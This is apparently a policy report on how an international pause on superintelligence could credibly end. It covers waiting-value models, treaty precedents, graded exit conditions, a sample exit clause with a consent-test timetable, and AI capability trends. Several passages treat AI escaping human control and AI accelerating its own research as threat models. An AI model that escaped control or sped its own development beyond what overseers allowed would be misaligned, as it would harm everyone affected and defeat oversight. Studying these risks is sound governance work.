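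## How vague conditions affect whether a pause is believed

A moratorium is credible when each party expects the others to keep it and expects it to end once its exit condition is met, but not before. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals who fear its lead in AI, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the other side will keep. Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission showed that parties must also believe a pause will end.

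A vague condition for ending a pause can weaken belief in the pause in two opposite ways. If the condition looks impossible to meet, governments prepare to abandon the pause, for example by stockpiling chips or paying for secret research. If it looks easy to meet, companies keep their teams and chips ready and lobby to end the pause. The same phrase can have both effects at once. An American company might take "strong public buy-in" to mean one good poll, while a Chinese official takes it to mean a world referendum that will never happen. Each would then see the other's preparations as a sign of bad faith.

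Staying ready to resume training pays only if the pause seems fairly close to ending. Suppose being able to start training on the first day is worth $10 billion to a company, keeping its team and chips idle costs $1 billion a year, and money a year away is worth 95% of money now. Staying ready is then worthwhile if the chance of the pause ending within the year is above about 10.5%. A company that has paid to stay ready also has a strong reason to press officials to read the condition generously. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites Nvidia's successful lobbying of the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

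### What waiting is worth

A simple model shows when a distant exit would tempt a government to break the pause. Let V be the value of resuming lawfully, and let *d* be the discount factor, so that a benefit a year away is worth *d* times the same benefit now. At the end of each year there is a chance *p* that the pause ends. The chance that it ends after exactly one year is *p*, after two years (1 − *p*)*p*, after three years (1 − *p*)²*p*, and so on. Discounting each possible exit and adding them all up gives the value of waiting:

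V·*p*·*d* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)·*d*)

| Yearly chance of exit | Average wait | Value of waiting if *d* = 0.95 | Value of waiting if *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 0.90V | 0.67V |
| 5% | 20 years | 0.49V | 0.17V |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.16V | 0.04V |

Suppose breaking the pause is worth 0.4V, after allowing for sanctions and the chance of getting caught. A patient government, with a discount factor of 0.95, would need a yearly chance of exit of about 3.5% to break even, so it would wait if the chance were 5% but not if it were 1%. A government that cares mainly about the next election might have a discount factor of 0.8 and would need a yearly chance of about 17%.

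Uncertainty about what the condition means makes waiting even less attractive. If a patient government thinks the yearly chance of exit is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, waiting is worth 0.53V to it. If the condition were clear and the chance were 25.5%, the average of the two, waiting would be worth 0.83V. A drafter can therefore make a pause easier to keep by defining the condition clearly, without making the condition easier to meet.

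A fixed end date has the further advantage that waiting becomes more valuable as the date approaches. If everyone is sure that the pause will end in five years, waiting is worth 0.77V at the start and 0.95V when one year remains. If the pause instead has a constant chance of ending each year, a government that has already waited ten years can expect to wait as much longer as it did at the start.

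The model leaves out a lot. The chance of exit would change as research progressed, and V would shrink if a country outside the pause took the lead. Most importantly, breaking the pause carries no risk of disaster in this model, although that risk is the main reason for having a pause.

### How fear of disaster changes the choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that has raced has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both states. The model centres on C, the cost of losing control, measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

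If the states are equally capable, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses when

C ≥ ½ × W ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the chance that a racing winner stays in control, which is 0.85. B measures how much racing improves a state's chances. It equals (1 − *s*) ÷ σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), C must be at least about 1.6. Pausing while the rival races requires much more fear, with C at least about 8.9.

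Between those two figures the race is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to copy the other. In an example from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supposes that the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Rushing then lowers the risk by ten points if the rival is going to rush, but raises it by 40 points if the rival is going to hold back. Governments can therefore bring about the race they predict by announcing that the other side is bound to cheat.

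The waiting model can include the harm from losing control. Suppose a government that broke the pause would certainly win, with the same 15% risk of losing control. If winning is worth V and losing control is C times as bad, breaking the pause would be worth 0.85V − 0.15CV. That is 0.40V if C is 3, but only 0.10V if C is 5. Waiting is worth more than 0.10V to a patient government, even if the chance of exit is only 1% a year. So a government that greatly fears superintelligence may keep a pause that has almost no prospect of ending. The exit condition matters more to governments that doubt the danger, which are also the most likely to leave.

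Roussel and colleagues infer from expert statements, polls and safety summits that states increasingly recognise how harmful losing control would be. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump's dismissal of the warnings in September 2026 suggests the opposite for at least one of the two governments that matter most. Two members of the team also work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement. The team's model has only one round of decisions, so it cannot show whether a pause that is sensible at the start will still hold years later.

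### Why trust can run down

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how trust changes during a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Neither may build more capable AI, but both keep acquiring chips. If the follower cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it drew closer. If it waited before cheating, its extra chips would cut that time to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The gap in capability would look unchanged, but by then the leader would have less than half as long to notice and respond.

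A shorter response time requires more inspection, but each country will pay for inspection only up to what it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, the inspection required reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. Halving the cost of inspection would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and could verify this, the agreement would last until month 25.5. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible without cheaper inspection.

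Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last. They do suggest that even an international halt could end before a slow consent test finishes, if the stock of chips keeps growing. In Gan's main example, a test that took almost two years, as Ireland's on abortion did, would outlast the agreement even if it began on the first day.

A known restart date can reduce the temptation to cheat. Near the end of a three-year pause, a follower that cheated would not have time to overtake the leader before the leader could lawfully resume. The leader does not have this reassurance if the condition for resuming has no date.

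The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Under this proposal, known as Plan A, computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought, a research organisation, worries about countries accumulating this much computing power. It calculates from the AI Futures Project's own estimates that if the deal collapsed in 2040, self-improving AI would progress about 600 times faster than without the extra chips. Forethought suggests limiting chip production first and leaving room for some progress in software.

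Plan A is meant to deter cheating by putting American data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. This resembles what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible. But a country that destroyed a cheating rival's data centers would expect to lose its own in return. Forethought doubts that a government would accept that loss, especially if a new president had taken office or popular support for the pause had faded.

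A pause that failed could leave the world worse off than no pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists the possible consequences: the political will would be gone, the leader would have used up its lead, and there would be more chips for the race that followed. The post still concludes that a simple slowdown would probably be better than nothing. That is plausible for a short pause, but the risk increases the longer the pause lasts without a workable way to end it.

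### The argument over "until proven safe"

Within days of the Statement's launch in October 2025, people were arguing about its vagueness. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, records the exchange. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thought any real policy to carry out the Statement would be much less pleasant to sign. He said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but he was concerned about "until proven safe", his paraphrase of the safety condition, because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

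Ball explained his objection more fully in a later debate with Max Tegmark, which Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* transcribes. He argued that researchers cannot determine by speculation whether a superintelligent system is safe, so they have to build at least large parts of it. If the law allows only one group to do so, that group becomes a monopoly, perhaps one that governments run together.

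The first half of this argument describes a real problem. If experts need evidence from systems that nobody may build, there is almost no chance of meeting the conditions for ending the pause, however long it lasts. But the Statement asks for broad scientific consensus, which is less than proof, and a moratorium could let developers build slightly more capable systems under inspection and study each one before going further. The risk of a monopoly is harder to remove. Licensing several laboratories would spread the power but also create more ways for dangerous results to leak.

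The writer Scott Alexander defended stating an aim before a method, arguing that people can start to work out specific plans once they know that many others share their aim. There is some evidence that this works. Mowshowitz refused to sign the more specific 2023 letter but signed the Statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also signed it, although he would have worded it differently. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, also contrasts the 2023 letter's specific policy and clear time frame with the breadth of the later coalition (CAIS).

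Vagueness may not be the main reason for that breadth, since AI had improved a great deal between the two letters. Alexander's argument also applies better to a petition than to a treaty. Signing a petition commits nobody to stop work, so signatories can disagree without consequence about what should end a pause. Once companies have stopped, whether they may start again depends on how that disagreement is resolved. Campaigners can leave the wording open while they gather support, but negotiators would have to settle it before governments sign.

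Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour. He said people were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence is.

The comparison with child labour laws is a good defence of starting a ban with rough definitions, because legislators can refine them later, but it is little help with ending one. Nobody campaigned to ban child labour only until the public approved of it. The ban ends for each child on a birthday, which an employer can easily check. Ball accepted that the abolition of slavery was a reasonable comparison, but abolition was also meant to be permanent. Both examples support the unconditional ban that he said he could have ignored.

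In the later debate, Tegmark proposed avoiding the need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that a system met safety standards, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor has to show that a meltdown is very unlikely. Ball replied that this was a licensing system, and that once it existed, people who stood to lose from AI would press for further conditions, such as that a model cause no job losses.

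Any open-ended condition for resuming AI development creates a serious risk that the pause will not be believed. This is also a reason to keep the safety finding separate from public consent. Voters may legitimately refuse to resume because they fear for their jobs, but experts who withheld a safety finding for that reason would be going beyond the question they were asked, which is whether development is safe.

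### How earlier treaties arranged their endings

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) is the most direct study of how an AI pause should end. It covers nine earlier treaties, and none lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how long the treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied member can leave.

| Treaty | Length | Notice to withdraw | What happened |
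|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, now indefinite | Three months | North Korea left in 2003, but many members dispute that its withdrawal was valid |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
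| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left, but members accuse one another of cheating |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and its Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| START, on nuclear arms, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Later treaties replaced it, and the last of these expired in 2026 |
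| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year | Nobody has left, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |

Most of these treaties did not need a condition for success, because their members did not expect to allow biological weapons again, whereas a pause is meant to end. If an AI treaty did not say how it would end, its members would not necessarily be free to leave. Under the general law of treaties, a member usually cannot withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause unless all the parties agree, or unless they intended or implied a right to leave. A member may also have a narrow ground for withdrawing if circumstances change fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a member would be most likely to invoke this ground if a country outside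 the treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

### Grading the ways out

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Each time an exit condition is met, they raise the limit. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even if interested parties try to meet it artificially.
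- Verifiability is how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty is how far each state keeps control of its own policy, including a way to leave.
- Precedent is whether earlier agreements have used such a condition successfully.

Finke ranks the criteria in that order of importance, except that sovereignty comes ahead of verifiability. For this ranking, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to make them much richer. Public consent is not among the study's seven types of condition, but the last two rows of the table apply the same criteria to it.

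| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
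| Conditions that the parties write later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Public consent, as the Statement words it | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Public consent, with a fixed question, public and threshold | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

Public consent gets a low grade for accuracy because a vote measures what people will accept, not how dangerous a system is. If the pause is partly meant to stop companies from imposing a risk without permission, consent measures that part directly and should get a higher grade. Specifying the question, who can vote and the share of votes required makes the result much easier to verify. But consent cannot get a high grade for verifiability while outsiders cannot confirm that people in China are free to vote no.

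On sovereignty, a government could still withdraw, but its own voters or another country's could prevent a lawful restart. Precedent is poor because none of the nine treaties contains such a condition, and nobody has tested the one that scientists set for heritable genome editing. By these criteria, public consent would be a bad replacement for a safety finding. But Finke's criteria cover what governments would want from a treaty and do not include legitimacy. The table therefore leaves out one reason to add consent, which is that a drafter may also want the losing side to accept the result.

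Progress in preparedness, meaning both safety research and society's readiness for AI, gets the best grade for accuracy but is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model give harmful answers to ten test questions, and nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If the first result had been the condition for ending a pause, the pause would have ended by mistake.

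### Staged incidents

Finke points out that an exit condition based on the absence of accidents gives anyone who wants the pause to continue a reason to cause one. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a deliberate incident would hardly stand out. Companies that wanted to resume development would have a reason to hide accidents or blame them on users. And a few years without accidents during a pause would be weak evidence of what more powerful systems would do afterwards.

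A staged incident could also affect a public consent test, because it could frighten voters even if the law has no clause about accidents. Suppose 62% of the public want to resume and the threshold is 60%. An attack that turned three in every hundred people against resuming would keep the pause in place. The law could require independent investigators to report on the cause of any serious incident before the vote, and allow one short postponement for them to finish. It should not allow unlimited postponements, because a saboteur could then block the vote indefinitely by repeating the attack.

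### Whether a treaty can write its exit later

Finke recommends a pause of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to deal with AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A member could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

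Finke's proposal is based on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke, however, would impose limits at once and leave only the exit conditions for later. This suits a subject on which experts know too little to write good conditions now. It also gives everyone a date, and in the waiting model a guaranteed exit after five years is worth as much as an 18% chance of exit each year.

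If extending the treaty requires everyone's agreement, a country that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse the two-year extension and wait for the treaty's end date. Finke notes that companies confident of this would spend the last years preparing to expand. If the pause instead continued until everyone agreed to end it, a country that wanted it to be permanent could block any decision to end it. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide, which would prevent a single country from controlling the result but make the treaty less attractive to countries outside the group.

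Scher and colleagues mention several things that should happen before the halt in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty ends, including a consensus that methods of controlling superintelligence work, strong safeguards against misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Some people who prefer a managed slowdown object that the draft has no exit plan at all, which is too harsh given these conditions. Scher and colleagues leave the length of the halt to world leaders, who would weigh the risks and benefits. Defenders of the draft can reasonably say that people who have seen the results of years of research will judge better than anyone writing in 2025.

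The objection to vague conditions is stronger as a point about credibility. A government deciding whether to join a pause would have to guess how its rivals would interpret "consensus", and whether they would use that discretion to prolong the pause. Scher and colleagues could answer much of this objection without predicting how the science will develop, by specifying who would assess the evidence, how often they would report and what would happen if they disagreed.

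Finke's notice period is four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center, so members would have time to react if an outsider started to catch up. But many public consultations take longer than that. A government that expected to lose a six-month consent test could claim extraordinary events, give notice when the test began, and be free to resume before the votes were counted.

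## A worked exit clause and its timetable

Drafters could spare governments this guesswork by specifying every missing detail before the pause begins. The clause below shows how a treaty between the United States, China and other countries might do this. Its numbers are examples, and negotiators would argue over most of them.

> 1. Nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or do research that would let smaller training runs produce equally capable models.
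> 2. Every March, a panel of 15 scientists, none of them paid by an AI developer, reports on whether the limit can rise tenfold. The panel makes a favourable safety finding if at least 12 members agree that the yearly chance of an AI disaster killing more than 10,000 people would stay below 1 in 100,000.
> 3. Within a week of a favourable finding, an independent electoral commission in each member country begins a public consent test. Ministers cannot change the test's dates.
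> 4. An assembly of 150 citizens, chosen by lottery, spends eight days hearing both sides. It may attach any condition that two-thirds of its members support and that inspectors can check. It also votes on the increase and publishes the result.
> 5. The commission posts this question to every registered voter: "Should the limit on AI training rise tenfold, under the conditions listed here?" The scientists' estimates of the risk, and of what would be lost by waiting, appear above the question.
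> 6. The public consents if at least 60% of the votes are yes and yes voters make up at least 30% of the electorate.
> 7. The legislature then has four weeks to accept or reject the increase, without amending it. It cannot accept an increase that the public has refused.
> 8. Once four-fifths of the members, including the United States and China, have consented, the limit rises for all members at the same time. Where independent observers find that people cannot safely campaign for a no vote, the government's signature counts as state consent.
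> 9. Each further increase needs a new finding and a new vote, and must come at least a year after the last. The scientists can suspend an increase at any time.
> 10. If a step fails or does not happen, the limit stays where it is. At least 52 weeks must pass between votes.
> 11. If the treaty's technical body confirms that a country outside the treaty is within six months of overtaking the members, the members' legislatures may, by two-thirds majorities, bring an increase into force before the public votes. They may do so only after a favourable safety finding, and the increase ends if the public votes no. A member must give 12 months' notice to withdraw from the treaty.

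| Choice | Reason | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A safety finding every March | Governments cannot avoid the question by never asking it | A report whenever the scientists are ready |
| Agreement of 12 scientists out of 15 | One or two dissenters cannot block a vote | A simple majority of the scientists |
| A question about one increase | Voters know what a yes would allow | A general question about ending the pause |
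| An electoral commission in charge | It gains nothing from either answer | A new international body |
| An assembly first | Its members can write conditions | A deliberative poll, which is quicker |
| A postal vote for everyone | The losing side has taken part | A random postal survey, which is cheaper |
| A 60% threshold | A mistaken yes may be impossible to correct | A simple majority in two votes a year apart |
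| The legislature last | It can react to new evidence and gives the change legal force | A yes vote that takes effect automatically |
| Tenfold increases | Inspectors can look for problems at each stage | Full release after one vote |
| No change without a clear yes | A needless delay is easier to correct than a disaster | A sunset clause, such as Finke's five-year limit |
| 52 weeks between votes | A government cannot keep asking until it gets a yes | A gap of 26 weeks |

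The risk figure in paragraph 2 is the weakest part of the clause. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI disaster with nearly the precision that aviation engineers achieve, so a favourable finding might be impossible for many years. Members' legislatures should choose the figure early in the pause, after consulting the public, and the scientists should only apply it.

The 30% rule in paragraph 6 stops a small number of voters from raising the limit. Only yes votes count towards the 30%, so opponents could not defeat a proposal by staying at home, as they could if the rule set a minimum turnout.

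A 60% threshold is harder to justify for a single step than for full release, since members could lower the limit again. But they could not reliably take back a dangerous model trained in the meantime. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a country could hardly prove to others that it had deleted every copy. A few chips are enough to run a frontier model, even though training one may take 10,000 or more.

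Keeping the limit in place by default gives people who want a permanent pause a reason to obstruct the process. Fixed dates and an independent commission make obstruction harder, although a government could still underfund the commission.

### The timetable in weeks

Setting up the assembly takes longer than any other step. DemocracyNext allows at least two months for designing an assembly and winning officials' commitment, and says the lottery can take another two. *The Governance of a Citizens' Assembly*, its template for dividing up the work, puts the start of design three to four months before the first meeting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found that about half of the deliberative processes it studied needed at least 12 weeks of preparation, and nearly all needed at least five.

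Those processes averaged 3.7 full days of meetings, spread over 6.6 weeks. *What does the standard say?*, a set of criteria from the British participation charity Involve, requires at least 30 hours over four days. National assemblies have often sat for 15 to 25 days, so the eight days in the clause are a compromise and may be too few for such a difficult subject. British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform spent almost ten months on a new voting system, held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions.

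The vote itself can be fairly quick. British Columbia's assembly reported on 10 December 2004, according to Ratner's *The BC Citizens' Assembly*, and the referendum came 23 weeks later, alongside a provincial election. Australia moved faster in 2017, when its statistics bureau mailed a question on same-sex marriage to every registered voter. The result came 14 weeks after the government announced the survey, and eight of those weeks were for replies. Parliament changed the law about three weeks later.

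| Step | New assembly | Standing assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Design, briefing and fact-checking | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Lottery | 8 weeks | None |
| Assembly meetings | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Assembly's report and ballot papers | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Postal vote | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Count and audit | 1 week | 1 week |
| Legislature's vote | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| **Total** | **39 weeks** | **24 weeks** |

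A standing assembly would therefore save about 15 weeks, mostly because its members would be chosen and its briefing prepared before the safety finding arrives. The guides give no figure, so this is an estimate. Companies would also have much longer to lobby the members. OECD's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (2021) sets out eight models for making deliberation permanent, and DemocracyNext considers permanent assemblies easier and cheaper to run.

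Under a treaty that worked, 39 weeks would be acceptable. A country pausing alone would have time only for the shorter version, and even those 24 weeks would use up most of its lead. Scher and colleagues put that lead at about six months, or 26 weeks, and Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months.

The yearly cycle has a drawback too. If a first increase took effect 39 weeks after a March finding, the scientists would have only about three months' experience of the new limit before reporting on the next increase. They could withhold a favourable finding until they had seen more, but that would delay the next increase by a year.

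### How far AI could advance in nine months

Time horizons are one way to measure how much AI advances if development continues while people are consulted. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026.

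Over a 39-week process, the models' task horizon would double 2.5 times, growing by a factor of 5.7. Models that could do 27-hour tasks when the scientists reported would be doing tasks of about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, when the legislature voted. Voters would be consenting to a risk that the scientists had estimated for much weaker systems. Over the 24-week version, the horizon would double about 1.5 times and reach about 80 hours.

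The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

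A pause that worked would remove most of this problem. Nobody would train more capable models during the consultation, so people would vote on roughly the same technology the scientists had assessed. The consultation would delay the benefits of AI by nine months, but no member would gain a lead. Some pressure would remain, because people could find better ways to use existing models and countries could keep acquiring chips.

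### Why a limit on computing power is not enough

A limit on training computation alone would not have this effect, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found efficiency gains of two to six times a year, and the estimates Barnett collects range from three to 60 times.

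Each increase under the clause is tenfold, so algorithms that improve threefold a year would have the effect of a full increase in about 25 months. If they improved sixtyfold a year, they would do so in less than seven months, before a 39-week consultation had finished. People could vote against an increase and still get models as capable as those they had refused.

Some evidence suggests that a limit would slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If future innovations are similar, a fixed limit would hold back much of their benefit.

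But researchers do not need much computation to find new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two openly available models. About half would have been possible with no more than eight advanced chips, and a quarter needed almost no computation to test. Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped, so the two papers may both be right. Together they suggest that a limit would slow progress by an uncertain amount but not stop it.

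Neither paper covers a period when AI models were doing much of the research themselves. METR examined this at Anthropic in October 2026. Its central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that a shortage of computing power had not prevented this speed-up, but thinks it could limit later ones.

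For these reasons, paragraph 1 of the clause restricts research as well as computation. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues would enforce such restrictions partly by interviewing researchers, and estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. Interviews would work much less well once AI models could do the research without them. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people were using existing models for, which is harder than finding large training runs.

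### Five test cases

Suppose 58% of voters say yes. The limit stays where it is, and the public cannot vote again for 52 weeks. If 150 million Americans voted, the yes side would lose despite receiving 24 million more votes than the no side. British Columbia's electoral reformers were in almost the same position in 2005, and within months the government decided to hold a second referendum, as Policy Options' *BC electoral reform* (2005) reports. By the time of that vote in 2009, support had fallen to 39%, so a long gap between votes can show that a majority was temporary.

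The clause works badly if the majority lasts, because 58% of voters could keep losing for 20 years. Drafters who find that unacceptable could add Schwartzberg's rule of two majority votes, held a year apart, as a second way to pass. Adding it would be reasonable for the first increase, which would raise the limit to 10^25 FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' figures, that is two to two and a half times the computation used to train some near-frontier models of 2025.

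In the second case, 110 of the 150 assembly members support an increase, but only 48% of voters do. The public vote is decisive, so the limit stays. The assembly's conditions can be reused in the next attempt, and the commission could survey people who voted no to find out what would change their minds. But it would be hard to tell whether voters had rejected the increase or had used the vote to punish an unpopular government. The assembly's members had eight days to study the question, while many voters would have seen only a leaflet and some advertisements. If voters had supported the increase and the assembly had opposed it, the increase would go to the legislature, because 150 people are too few to block a national majority.

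No vote takes place unless the scientists make a favourable finding, even if polls show 70% support. If they discover a flaw in their finding after the public has voted yes, they can suspend the increase. These rules protect voters from consenting to a risk that nobody has assessed properly, but they also let four of the 15 scientists block a vote every year.

Finke warns that governments may be more or less cautious than an expert council, or may weigh mass unemployment against rarer disasters differently. The legislatures could respond by changing the acceptable level of risk, but they should have to do so at least a year before the next finding, so that they cannot choose a level to suit the result. After several refusals, a government might prefer to appoint scientists who are more likely to agree with it. No exit clause can prevent voters from electing a legislature that repeals the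 moratorium or leaves the treaty.

In the fourth case, free consultation is impossible in a member country, as observers would probably find in China. The Chinese government could give state consent within a day of the safety finding, but it would gain no head start, because the limit rises for everyone at once. It could also withhold its signature until other members made concessions on trade or Taiwan.

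This exception could cover more people than the rule. DemocracyNext cites research showing that 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2022, so if every country joined the treaty, governments could consent on behalf of most people. Some elected governments might also claim that unrest made a vote unsafe. The observers therefore have to decide when state consent can be used, which they could do only if the government let them in.

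Finally, suppose a country outside the treaty starts catching up in week 20 of the consultation. Members would first try to slow it down. The U.S. Senate's data center bill, for example, would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go much further, permitting sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. If these measures failed, paragraph 11 would let legislatures put the increase into effect while the public was still voting.

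Members might have time to finish the consultation anyway. Finke notes that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, though one developer has completed a frontier facility in about four. A country that started building in week 1 might finish before or after the vote, depending on the size of the site. Members would also rely largely on their own spy agencies for information about the site, and a government that wanted to resume would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

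The emergency power has two serious weaknesses. A no vote would end the increase but could not remove a model already trained under it. And if the rival appeared before any favourable safety finding, members could only try to stop it, keep the limit and risk being overtaken, or give notice to leave. Because leaving requires 12 months' notice, a government that expected to lose the lead in six months would probably break the treaty.
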